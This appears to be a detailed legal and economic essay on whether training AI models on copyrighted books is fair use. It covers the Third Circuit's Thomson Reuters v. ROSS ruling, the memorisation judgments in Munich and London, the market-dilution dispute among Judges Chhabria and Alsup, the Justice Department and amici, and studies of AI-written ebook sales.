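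At the hearing on 11 June 2026, ROSS's lawyer warned that the ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript. He relied mainly on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court had decided two months earlier. It held that a website probably made fair use of technical standards when it republished them word for word, because lawmakers had written the standards into building codes and the site was telling people what the law was. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the standards' owner lost partly because it failed to prove that the website took its customers, whereas ROSS conceded that its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user "at some level". *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross appeal* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the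 judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a substitute.

The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate decision on fair use in AI training. ROSS had argued that its purpose was new because it never showed a headnote to anyone. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that training the program was "an intermediate step" that arguably made the use slightly different (quoted in Jacobs, 2026, *A court just ruled that training an AI…*). But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS used them to build a service with the same purpose, so the court called its use minimally transformative at best.

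The court also explained why two precedents that AI developers favour did not help ROSS. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS aimed to keep its customers away from Westlaw. In the software cases, such as *Sega v. Accolade*, the copying was necessary to reach parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

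ROSS could have trained on questions written from scratch, perhaps with the same effect on Westlaw's sales, but the court treated that alternative as a reason why ROSS had no need to copy. This should worry developers who argue that copying a particular book, such as *The Herd*, caused no loss because they could have trained an equally good model without it. A court may reply that they therefore had no need to copy it. A developer would have a stronger argument than ROSS if it could show that no free material teaches a model to write as contemporary novels do.

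Brinsa reports that, on the remaining factors, the court found that the headnotes' factual character slightly favoured ROSS but the amount copied did not. Although ROSS had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, the judges found that it had taken more than it needed, because the opinions were freely available, and that each headnote was a complete work in itself. The court was harder on ROSS about the amount copied than Judge Bibas had been. It also counted ROSS's attempts to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials against the company, so far as good faith still matters.

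The market-effect factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters claimed three losses: customers who switched to the competing service, the exclusive use of its own content for AI training, and fees from a possible market in training data. The loss of customers is the hardest to dispute, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone has a right to a training fee.

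ROSS's customers read only public court opinions, so none of the outputs infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. The court still counted Thomson Reuters' loss against the copying done for training. The ruling is the strongest appellate support so far for considering the finished product's effect on the market as well as the training copies. It is weaker support for novelists, because ROSS itself sold the rival product and designed it to take Westlaw's customers. A chatbot has many uses, and usually a user, rather than the developer, decides to write a competing thriller with it.

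The court limited its ruling, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressing that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning that it created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had asked for such a limit. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it accepted that training might be fair in other circumstances and warned the court against trying to address every AI case. Thomson Reuters develops AI products itself, so it has reason to want a narrow rule.

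Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect the parties in pending AI suits to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. The title of an article by the Copyright Alliance's Kevin Madigan, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights-holders' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision on fair use and on merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger objection is serious for headnotes, since an editor who must state a legal rule accurately in 800 characters has few choices of wording. It would do little to help the developer of a model trained on thrillers. The argument about purpose applies more widely, but a chatbot's developer can truthfully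 say that its product has many purposes that a novel doesn't.

### Summaries that stand in for the original

A summary may save someone from reading the original while using few of its words. The law has long allowed people to report facts, but a detailed retelling of a story can infringe copyright, which can protect a novelist's plot and characters. In 1993 the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a guidebook that retold episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail, rejecting its fair-use defence.

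Judge Sidney Stein, who is handling the combined suits against OpenAI in New York, applied this distinction to ChatGPT in October 2025, when he refused to dismiss the authors' claims over its outputs. These outputs included a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to another book in the series. He held that a jury could find them substantially similar to Martin's novels because they used the novels' plots, characters and setting. He did not decide whether the outputs were fair use.

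Six months earlier he had dismissed a similar claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. He found that ChatGPT's bullet-point summaries of its articles differed too much from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Readers might still have skipped the articles after reading the summaries, but copyright gave the newsroom no claim over that loss if ChatGPT had copied only the facts.

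Publishers including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian* had more success against Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose Command system can search for news articles and answer questions from them. Cohere argued that its summaries only reported facts. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, Judge Colleen McMahon let the case proceed in November 2025 because some of the example summaries followed the articles' wording and structure closely enough for a jury to find copying. Like Judge Stein, she decided only whether the claims could go forward.

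Under these rulings, a summary's closeness to the original matters more than its effect on sales. A loose summary may take as many visits from a newspaper as a close one, but only the close one infringes. Publishers could still argue that the lost visits count against the copying that made the summaries possible. Thomson Reuters made a similar argument about lost customers, even though ROSS had not shown them any of its headnotes. The argument is strongest against a service like Cohere's, because it may fetch a fresh copy of an article and answer the question that would have brought a reader to it.

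### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model contains a work, the developer may infringe copyright by storing or distributing it, even before any user prompts it. Courts in London and Munich reached different results on this question a week apart in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because its models output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance, so the models must have memorised them. On 11 November it held that this memorisation was reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as numerical values spread through the weights. It found that the European exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception covers copying works to analyse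 them and a lasting copy in the model goes beyond that. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI appealed.

The photograph agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its image model, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its claim over outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download there. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's pictures. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

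The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. In GEMA's case, the model reproduced nine sets of lyrics nearly intact, and the Munich judges inferred that it contained the text. Getty argued that a model made by copying was an infringing copy even if it kept nothing, and did not try to prove that the weights contained its photographs. A British judge with evidence like that of Cooper and colleagues, who extracted almost all of a Harry Potter novel from Llama, would face the question of whether a model that contains a work is an infringing copy, which Getty's case did not raise.

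Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a novel affects how directly the developer causes the harm. When someone uses a chatbot to write a rival novel, the lost sale depends on that person's choices as well as on the training. If the weights contain the original novel, the developer distributes the book by publishing them. The loss may be small, since few people would go to the trouble of extracting the book, but the copy counts legally even if nobody does.

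## Market dilution: competing works that copy no one text

Someone can use a chatbot to write a thriller that takes no sentence, character or plot from any earlier book, and sell it to a reader who would otherwise have bought Bartz's *The Herd*. One such sale hardly matters to Bartz, but hundreds of thousands might. Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about whether this market dilution can count against fair use. Each still ruled for the developer on training, and by late November 2026 no American court had ruled against a developer because of market dilution.

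### Judge Chhabria's theory

Chhabria set out the theory in his *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He reasoned that because a person with a language model can produce a book with a small fraction of the usual time and creativity, people will make a great many and sell them or give them away. Some readers will choose these over books by human authors, and others will never notice the human-written ones because AI-made books crowd the online shops. Either way, authors earn less and have less reason to write, which is the outcome copyright exists to prevent.

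A developer is responsible only for the market dilution that its copying caused. Chhabria therefore compared the present with a world in which language models exist but developers did not train them on copyrighted books. A model trained only on out-of-copyright books might also produce many competing books. But the evidence in Meta's case suggested that training on books makes a model more creative and better at long texts, and that models generally improve with more text. To justify copying whole books, Meta had argued that a whole book trains a model better than half of one, and Chhabria noted that this argument weakened its position on market harm.

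The Supreme Court said in the 2 Live Crew case that only the harm of substitution counts. Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution," since a reader who buys a machine-written romance buys it in place of a human-written one. A parody or a harsh review lowers demand without giving readers a replacement. He also distinguished *Sega v. Accolade* because the rival games in that case gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's programs, while a language model writes better because of the expression in the books it was trained on.

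He attributed the lack of precedent to scale, since no earlier tool could produce millions of competing works. A single rival book that slightly resembles another does too little damage for a judge to worry about, and Google's book search could at most show people the books already in it.

Chhabria thought some authors were more exposed than others. He expected readers to keep buying Agatha Christie, but thought AI-written books could stop the next Christie from getting noticed, or from selling enough to keep writing. He expected Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* to keep selling while lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson lost buyers. Gardening guides, magazine articles, news, and typical romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable to him. He was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

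A developer's copying might therefore be fair use of Caro's book but not of an obscure biographer's, even if it copied both on the same day for the same purpose. Chhabria accepted this, writing that authors whose work is unlikely to face serious AI competition may be unable to defeat a fair-use defence.

A ruling against fair use would usually require the developer to pay for the work, not to stop using it. Chhabria refused to count the lost licence fee as a harm, on the ground that doing so would be circular. But an author who proves dilution can still charge that fee, because the developer then needs her permission.

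### Why Meta still won

The thirteen authors who sued Meta, most of them famous for fiction, argued that the model could repeat their words and that they had not received licensing fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the issue without a trial. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales. In reply, the authors cited a short passage in which one of their experts discussed reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon.

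Chhabria listed what that passage left open:

1. Could Llama itself write such books, or only some other company's model?
2. What were the books, and did they compete with, say, Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence?
3. How many sales did they take, and would they take more as models improved?
4. How much of the loss would have happened if developers could not copy the authors' books?

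Meta bore the burden of proof, and Chhabria accepted that it had not ruled out future harm. But Meta had offered some evidence and the authors had offered none, and he held that in that situation the fourth factor favors the defendant.

The authors replied that a judge could infer the harm. The Second Circuit had done so in 2024 when it ruled against the Internet Archive, which lent out scanned copies of publishers' books for free. Chhabria found that the Second Circuit's inference took far fewer steps. To infer dilution from Llama, he would have had to assume that people can and will write books with it, that readers will buy those books instead of human-written ones and, in particular, instead of these thirteen authors' books, and that Llama writes them meaningfully better because it trained on copyrighted work.

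Because the judge thought Meta's use was highly transformative, the authors needed a decisive win on market effect. Any evidence that a jury could have used in their favour would have sent that issue to trial. His remarks in favour of dilution were therefore dicta, meaning they were unnecessary to the result. In June 2026 the authors asked his permission to appeal early. Meta opposed the request, arguing that the ruling raised no novel legal question, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

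### Judge Alsup and the schoolchildren

Two days before Chhabria ruled, Judge Alsup of the same court rejected the same argument in one page of his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the *Bartz* case. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works but gave this no weight. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works, and that the Copyright Act seeks "to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition". Under this reasoning, better evidence of market dilution would not have helped Bartz, whereas it might have saved the case against Meta.

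Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person with a chatbot can generate countless books in a fraction of the time. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls it absurd, also because of the speed and scale. Neither reply fully answers Alsup, who had already assumed an explosion of competing works. His objection concerned the kind of loss, whatever its size.

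Chhabria's treatment of *Sega* is a better answer. Competition usually falls outside copyright because the competitor gained nothing from the protected part of the original, but a language model does gain from it. Alsup's own account of the facts supports this, since he accepted that Anthropic valued books like Bartz's for their creative expression and could instead have paid staff writers to produce examples of good prose.

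Children also learn from the expression in books, but a child who reads a novel makes no copy of it, so the question of fair use does not arise. A developer makes many copies to train a model and needs a defence for them.

### The Copyright Office against the Justice Department

The Copyright Office had accepted the dilution theory in May 2025, about six weeks before either ruling, in the pre-publication version of its report on training. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but it read the statute's reference to the "effect" of a use on the market as broad enough to cover AI-made works that compete without copying. It thought the speed and scale of AI production made the risk serious. The Office advises Congress and cannot bind judges. The White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she was still contesting her removal in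 September 2026.

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice opposed the dilution theory in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI. The department argues that the Copyright Office's view deserves no deference and that Chhabria adopted the theory "without the benefit of briefing". The second claim is overstated, because his order records that Meta and a group of law professors had argued against dilution, although the authors suing Meta had barely argued for it.

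The Justice Department treats training as a separate use, so nothing users later produce can count against training. It adds that even if outputs did matter, an output that does not substantially resemble the protected parts of a work cannot cause a harm that copyright recognises, since a genre is an idea that anyone may use. This second argument has looked weaker since 29 September, when the Third Circuit counted Westlaw's lost customers against ROSS, although none of ROSS's outputs infringed. Developers can still distinguish the case, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that only infringing outputs can cause a relevant loss.

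The filing also strengthens Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren with an example in which the learner made copies. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The Justice Department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, she should have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

This exaggerates Chhabria's theory. Any infringement would lie in the typing, not in each later book. He would also ask whether Hemingway's market would suffer substantially if every aspiring writer did the same, and a writer with a typewriter finishes perhaps a dozen or two books in a lifetime. Didion copied whole stories to improve her own prose, then sold work to some of the same readers, so the example still shows how heavily the theory relies on scale.

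### The briefs before Judge Stein

Judge Stein, who is hearing the combined suits against OpenAI, may be the next judge to decide the question. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the *New York Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft put their arguments for summary judgment to him on 4 September 2026. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outsiders filed 56 amicus briefs, which she thinks is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, counted at least 44 that discuss dilution. Only the market for training licences drew more comment.

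The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs draw on *Kadrey* in their brief, arguing that OpenAI meant its models to write books that sell. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria said in a footnote that even the first factor would count against a developer that designed a model to make competing works, but he found no sign that Meta had done so. The plaintiffs quote OpenAI employees who called their models "very very good at writing stories" and expected "economic disruption". Entertainment unions, in a brief that Kang quotes, add an early employee's prediction that each improvement in the models would make genre fiction writers more afraid of losing their Amazon readers to OpenAI.

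The public version of the authors' brief blacks out much of this evidence, so outsiders cannot yet judge its strength. It is already better than anything the authors offered in *Kadrey*. But it shows only that OpenAI expected authors to lose sales, and the law does not count every loss that a company can foresee. A theatre critic, for example, can foresee that a harsh review will reduce ticket sales, but the law ignores that loss.

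The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI and Microsoft have admitted they could have built a working general-purpose model without these books. That helps the plaintiffs on the first factor, where a copyist has to justify its copying. It seems to hurt them on the fourth, because if the model would have been just as good without the books, the copying did not cause the competition. The Authors Guild avoids this problem by arguing that a model can recommend a park or write computer code without having trained on *A Game of Thrones*, but that good prose in the training data makes it more likely to write prose that competes with novels. If the evidence supports this, it answers Chhabria's fourth question.

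OpenAI (2026) argues that the dilution theory would make copyright law forbid competition from the new expression it is meant to encourage. OpenAI's best precedent may be *Sony v. Bleem*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000. Bleem sold software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, and it put screenshots of Sony's games in its advertisements. The court held that market share lost to a product that made no use of Sony's copyrighted material was not a relevant harm. The authors can distinguish *Bleem* on the same ground as *Sega*, because the screenshots did nothing to make Bleem's software work better. OpenAI also quotes the treatise writer William Patry, who calls the dilution theory "nuts".

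OpenAI cites Chhabria's opinion against the plaintiffs, who include George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, because he expected readers of such well-known authors to stay loyal. OpenAI's economist found no drop in the plaintiffs' sales that he could attribute to its products, and the company says the plaintiffs cannot name anyone who bought an AI-written book instead of theirs. The Authors Guild replies that the plaintiffs need no such figures, because the Second Circuit lets judges infer harm by logic. Stein, unlike Chhabria, is bound by that court's rulings. But in the Second Circuit's Internet Archive case, readers got whole copies of the publishers' books for free, and a lost sale is easier to infer from a free copy than from a new novel by someone else.

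The last reply briefs were due on 6 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Stein had not ruled by late November.

### Ordinary competition, genre and the reach of the rule

The Authors Alliance, in the brief that Kang describes, calls market dilution "ordinary competition". OpenAI argues that if the law does not count a kind of loss, it cannot start counting it just because there may be more of it. Chhabria would reply that the law always counted such losses in principle, and that judges ignored them because one rival book takes so few sales.

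The dispute depends on which of these accounts is right, and the older cases do not settle it. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit disregarded sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact, which concerns the kind of loss. In the same passage, the court said that some loss of sales is not enough without a meaningful or significant effect, which concerns its size. Precedent favours OpenAI on the whole, because before 2025 no court had relied on dilution to reject fair use. The authors' best reply is that copyright exists to encourage writing, and a novelist who cannot earn a living stops writing whether or not her rivals copied her sentences.

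OpenAI's supporters can also argue that copyright exists to give the public more new work. People use chatbots to write, and the Justice Department points out that the *New York Times* lets its own writers use them to plan and edit articles. On this view, a judge who counts every AI-assisted novel as a loss ignores the readers who enjoyed it. Chhabria considered such benefits and thought they slightly favoured Meta, but he would not let them outweigh substantial harm to authors.

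The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the market dilution theory because copyright gives nobody control of a genre. It argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, Julia Quinn has no right to keep those books off the market. That is true, but the theory would not give her that right. She would be suing the AI developer for copying *Bridgerton*, and the people who wrote the rival romances could go on selling them.

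The objection does show that dilution can harm writers who cannot sue for it. A romance novelist whose books never went into the training data loses the same readers to the same AI-made novels as Quinn does, but she has no claim because nobody copied her. If dilution were the wrong that copyright was meant to cure, it would be strange to compensate only some of its victims. Defenders of the theory can answer that fair use often works this way, since copying determines who may sue and market harm determines whether the copyist has a defence.

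The Authors Alliance also warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Chhabria's reasoning applies only if a tool can produce competing works in great numbers and produces them better because of the expression its developer copied. Search engines and plagiarism checkers fall outside it because they produce no competing works, but machine translation probably falls within it. OpenAI mentions that researchers trained earlier language software on unlicensed books and articles, work that led to Google Translate. A translator who lost commissions to a system trained on their published translations could make nearly the same argument as Chhabria. The rule would therefore reach well beyond chatbots, and whether that counts against it depends on what one thinks translators are owed.

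### A collective harm and an individual right

Dilution affects everyone who writes in a genre, but a copyright protects only its owner's rights in one work. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) objected that Chhabria did not distinguish between copyright holders, existing authors and future authors. For example, he worried about the next Agatha Christie, who may have no book in any training set and so nothing to sue over. Christie's estate holds the copyrights, but he considered its sales safe.

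A judge weighing fair use may consider widespread copying and add up the effects of every developer copying every novel, so no author has to show that her own book, a minute share of a model's training data, made the difference. But the harm must be to the market for her own book, because the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work". Chhabria therefore wanted to know how AI-written books affected sales of Silverman's memoir, and a general decline in publishing would not be enough.

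Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, takes a middle position. In 2024 he distinguished direct from indirect substitution. Chhabria borrowed the terms but rejected Sag's conclusion that only infringing outputs count. Sag has since moved some way towards Chhabria. In the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed before Judge Stein in support of neither side, he argues that individual rights are a poor fit for the "speculative collective harms" that people call market dilution, but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

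The distinction depends on the word "expressive". The phrase most naturally describes an output that copies no protected passage but gives readers what they wanted from a particular author's expression. Someone who asks a chatbot for a new thriller as close as possible to Bartz's may well be replacing one of her books, while someone who wants any cheap thriller for a flight is not looking for her expression. On this reading, Sag would let a judge count the first lost sale and ignore the second, so the harm would again be to a particular author.

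A test like this requires less guesswork than Chhabria's, because the author need not show what has happened to a whole genre. But substitution is hard to prove, since few readers leave a record of what they would otherwise have bought. The best evidence is likely to be a request that names the author. The test also comes close to protecting an author's style, which copyright does not protect.

### Four lost sales of one novel

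Suppose four readers were about to buy Bartz's *The Herd*. The first instead buys a pirated copy extracted from a model that had memorised the novel. The second reads a chatbot's summary of the plot. The third buys an AI-written thriller that imitates Bartz's style but takes none of her plot, characters or sentences. The fourth buys an AI-written romance that has nothing to do with her. Bartz loses the same royalty each time. The table shows whether, under each position, the loss would count against the developer's decision to train on her book. A yes means only that the judge would weigh the lost sale, since no single sale would decide a case.

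| | Pirated copy from the model | AI summary | Imitation of Bartz | Unrelated AI romance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Alsup | Yes | Only if it infringes | No | No |
| Judge Chhabria | Yes | Yes, if it competes with the book | Yes, if such losses are substantial | Only with proof that it competes with thrillers |
| OpenAI | Yes | Only if it reveals enough of the book to replace it | No | No |
| Justice Department | No, only against the output | No, only against an infringing output | No | No |
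| Sag | Yes | Probably only if it infringes | Possibly | No |

Bartz never alleged that the model had produced a copy, so Alsup did not have to rule on one, but he said that infringing outputs would make "a different case". If the first reader had instead used an ordinary pirate site, the loss would not normally count against the developer's training. Chhabria left one exception for developers that strengthened such sites by downloading from them. They might have to answer for the sites' other users, though the plaintiffs in Meta's case had no evidence that Meta had strengthened the sites.

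The summary probably does Bartz the least harm. OpenAI doubts that anyone who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short plot summary, and compares such summaries with those on Wikipedia. But a reader who only wanted to know how a thriller ends might settle for one. A summary that retold *The Herd* scene by scene could infringe, as Judge Stein has recognised for summaries of Martin's novels, and on most views the harm it caused would then count.

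The positions differ most clearly on the imitation. Alsup and OpenAI ignore it because it contains nothing Bartz owns, while Chhabria and Sag would at least consider it. Chhabria might still rule against Bartz if her readers proved so loyal that few switched.

Even Chhabria's theory does not easily cover the last sale. He described AI-made works similar enough in subject or genre to compete with the originals, and a romance competes with a thriller only for readers' money and time. If the lost sale had been a little-known author's romance instead of *The Herd*, it would have matched his own example, even though the person who wrote the AI romance would have done nothing different and the reader would have paid the same price for it.

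## What sales data show about the effect on human authors

Judge Chhabria wanted evidence that AI-written books take sales from human authors, but in June 2025 the authors suing Meta had almost none. Researchers have since collected much more, though most of it concerns self-published ebooks, stock pictures and online illustration, not traditionally published novels.

The most direct evidence on books comes from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which matched the full text of 14,419 self-published genre ebooks, about 60 per cent of them romance, to daily Amazon sales up to the end of June 2026.

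### Self-published novels on Amazon

The researchers started with genre fiction self-published between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles with almost no sales and drew a random sample without looking at the text. They then bought or borrowed the books, or asked the authors for copies, and ran every chapter through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that labels short stretches of text. A book's score is the percentage of stretches that Pangram did not label as human-written. The researchers classed a score of zero as "no AI text", anything up to 25 per cent as "light", and anything higher as "substantial". None of the books included a statement about whether it contained AI text.

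The table covers each book's launch, meaning any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale.

| | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sold on average about half as many copies as books with none. They made up only 10 per cent of the best-selling 5 per cent of the sample.

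However, their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The 12.1 per cent in the table is lower because it pools launches from the whole period, including the months when hardly anyone was selling AI-written novels.

A few of these books earned a lot. The most successful took $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission. Sellers can also make money from many books that each sell poorly. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. That is about 250 copies a book, which would be a poor return on months of writing but may be a good one on a day's work with a chatbot. Amazon's upload limit still allows three titles a day, as Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune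 in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*.

### Why revenue per book seems to have halved

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the sample's quarterly revenue rose 8.9-fold, but the number of books selling at least one copy per quarter rose 19.2-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell to about 46 per cent of its starting level. Copies sold rose only 7.3-fold, so average copies sold per book fell to 38 per cent of the starting level, at a somewhat higher price. Rogelberg's article presents the gap between growth in revenue and growth in the number of selling books as a sign of falling revenue per book.

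The 46 per cent figure is a poor measure of what authors lost, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Books usually sell best at launch. Every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, but most were well past launch three years later, so the average would have fallen even if nobody had used AI to write novels.

Suppose that authors release 100 books every quarter, and that each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every quarter after that. Average revenue per book is $1,000 in the first quarter. By the thirteenth, 1,300 books are on sale, of which 100 earn $1,000 and 1,200 earn $200, so the average has fallen to about $262, or 26 per cent of its starting level, even though each new book earns as much as earlier books did at the same age. The 8.9-fold growth also does not mean that readers spent nine times as much on genre fiction, because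 the sample leaves out the older books they were also buying in early 2023.

Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore also compare books at the same age, using each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days. On this measure, revenue per selling book was still lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. It rose in 2024, though, for books with and without AI text. AI-written books were already multiplying that year, so something else must also have been affecting revenue.

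### Whether AI-written books caused the fall

Average revenue can fall without any author losing money. If ten novelists earn $1,000 each and ten AI-written books are then released and earn nothing, average revenue halves while the novelists earn the same as before. To rule this out, the researchers looked separately at books with no AI text, and revenue for these also fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of the eight genres.

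That leaves other explanations, such as readers spending less on ebooks in general or more people writing novels without AI. The researchers' main answer is that fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre where AI text arrived latest and was least common, was the only one where revenue per book rose among books with no AI text. It rose by 35 per cent. They argue that if the whole ebook market had been shrinking, this genre should have shrunk too.

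Fantasy, the exception, fits the theory, but it is a single genre and may simply have become more popular. If its new readers came from other genres, that would explain both its rise and some of the fall elsewhere. The researchers call their comparisons observational, since genres differ in many ways besides how much AI text they contain.

The researchers also found that books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI-written releases, and about 63 per cent in those with the most. They ranked only the books in their sample, so these rankings are not Amazon's own bestseller lists. Each list also has only 25 places, so every AI-written book that gets onto it pushes another book off, even if the other book sells as well as before.

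Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, can borrow books without paying for each one, so a new book competes for the same pool of borrowing. In genres where more books were available through the service, the lead in sales share that books with no AI text had over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This may be dilution, or it may just mean that subscribers will try an unknown author when it costs them nothing extra. The sales records also don't separate borrowing from buying, and the researchers multiplied every unit by the book's price, so a borrowed book may count as a full-price sale.

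Detector error probably matters little here. Pangram's reported false-alarm rate is 0.04 per cent. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 stretches in a novel, about one human-written novel in thirteen would get at least one false flag and end up in the "light" group. It would be almost impossible for false flags to cover 25 per cent of a novel. The researchers varied the cutoff from 10 to 50 per cent, and at every setting the AI-heavy books had a smaller share of sales than of titles.

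Two other kinds of error are harder to rule out. Sellers may disguise AI text well enough to evade the detector, and their books would then lower the average for books with "no AI text". The opposite error can occur because the score counts every passage that Pangram does not label human-written. A novelist who drafted her own book and had a chatbot polish it could be placed in the "substantial" group, and her sales would then count as a gain for AI.

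One of the five largest trade publishers supplied the sales data, under an agreement that forbids the researchers to release it. Large publishers own many copyrights and would benefit if courts accepted the dilution theory. Nothing suggests that the publisher influenced the results, and the researchers have published their code, but OpenAI's economists cannot rerun the analysis without the same records. OpenAI's finding that its products caused no detectable drop in the plaintiffs' sales is consistent with the study, because the plaintiffs include some of the best-known novelists in the United States and the study covers almost entirely self-published writers. Bartz's *The Herd*, published in 2020, is too old to be in the sample.

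The sales records also cannot show how many of these books would exist, or how well they would sell, if developers had never trained on copyrighted novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to answering this by counting rare phrases, which they define as phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Among the 50 highest-earning books in each group, rare phrases covered 45.0 per cent of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7 per cent in books with none. The figure for literary prize winners and nominees was 19.1 per cent.

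The gap between the two groups of bestsellers is real but modest, and human writers of popular fiction evidently reuse many phrases too. The method cannot trace a phrase to any one book or prove that a model copied it. The results do suggest that successful AI-written novels draw on the wording of published books, which might be harder for a model trained without such books.

The study is good evidence that AI-written books now make up a substantial share of sales in this market, and that human authors' revenue per book fell over the same period. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the fall, and gives no reliable figure for how much of the loss came from AI.

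### More books, and some gain for readers

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines a much larger part of the market and reaches a more positive conclusion. Monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of their work. Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books and found AI text in 30 per cent of new releases during 2023, 45 per cent during 2024 and more than 60 per cent at times in 2025.

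That is far above the 20 per cent in the genre-fiction study, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that had hardly ever sold. Reimers and Waldfogel also included non-fiction, and AI text was most common in travel and computing books. They found a higher share of AI books in science fiction and fantasy than in romance, which makes the fantasy exception in the other study seem less certain. But their category also includes science fiction and is not limited to self-published books.

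Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales records, so they used the number of reader ratings, which rises and falls with sales, and adjusted it for how long each book had been available. Books with AI text got about 61 per cent fewer ratings than comparable human-written books. Much of this gap arose because authors who had done badly before 2023 were more likely to turn to AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed each year, apparently because the models improved.

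If weaker authors are the ones who switch to AI, those who remain should be stronger on average, and their revenue per book should rise. That would make it harder to explain the fall in revenue for books with no AI text by a change in who was writing them.

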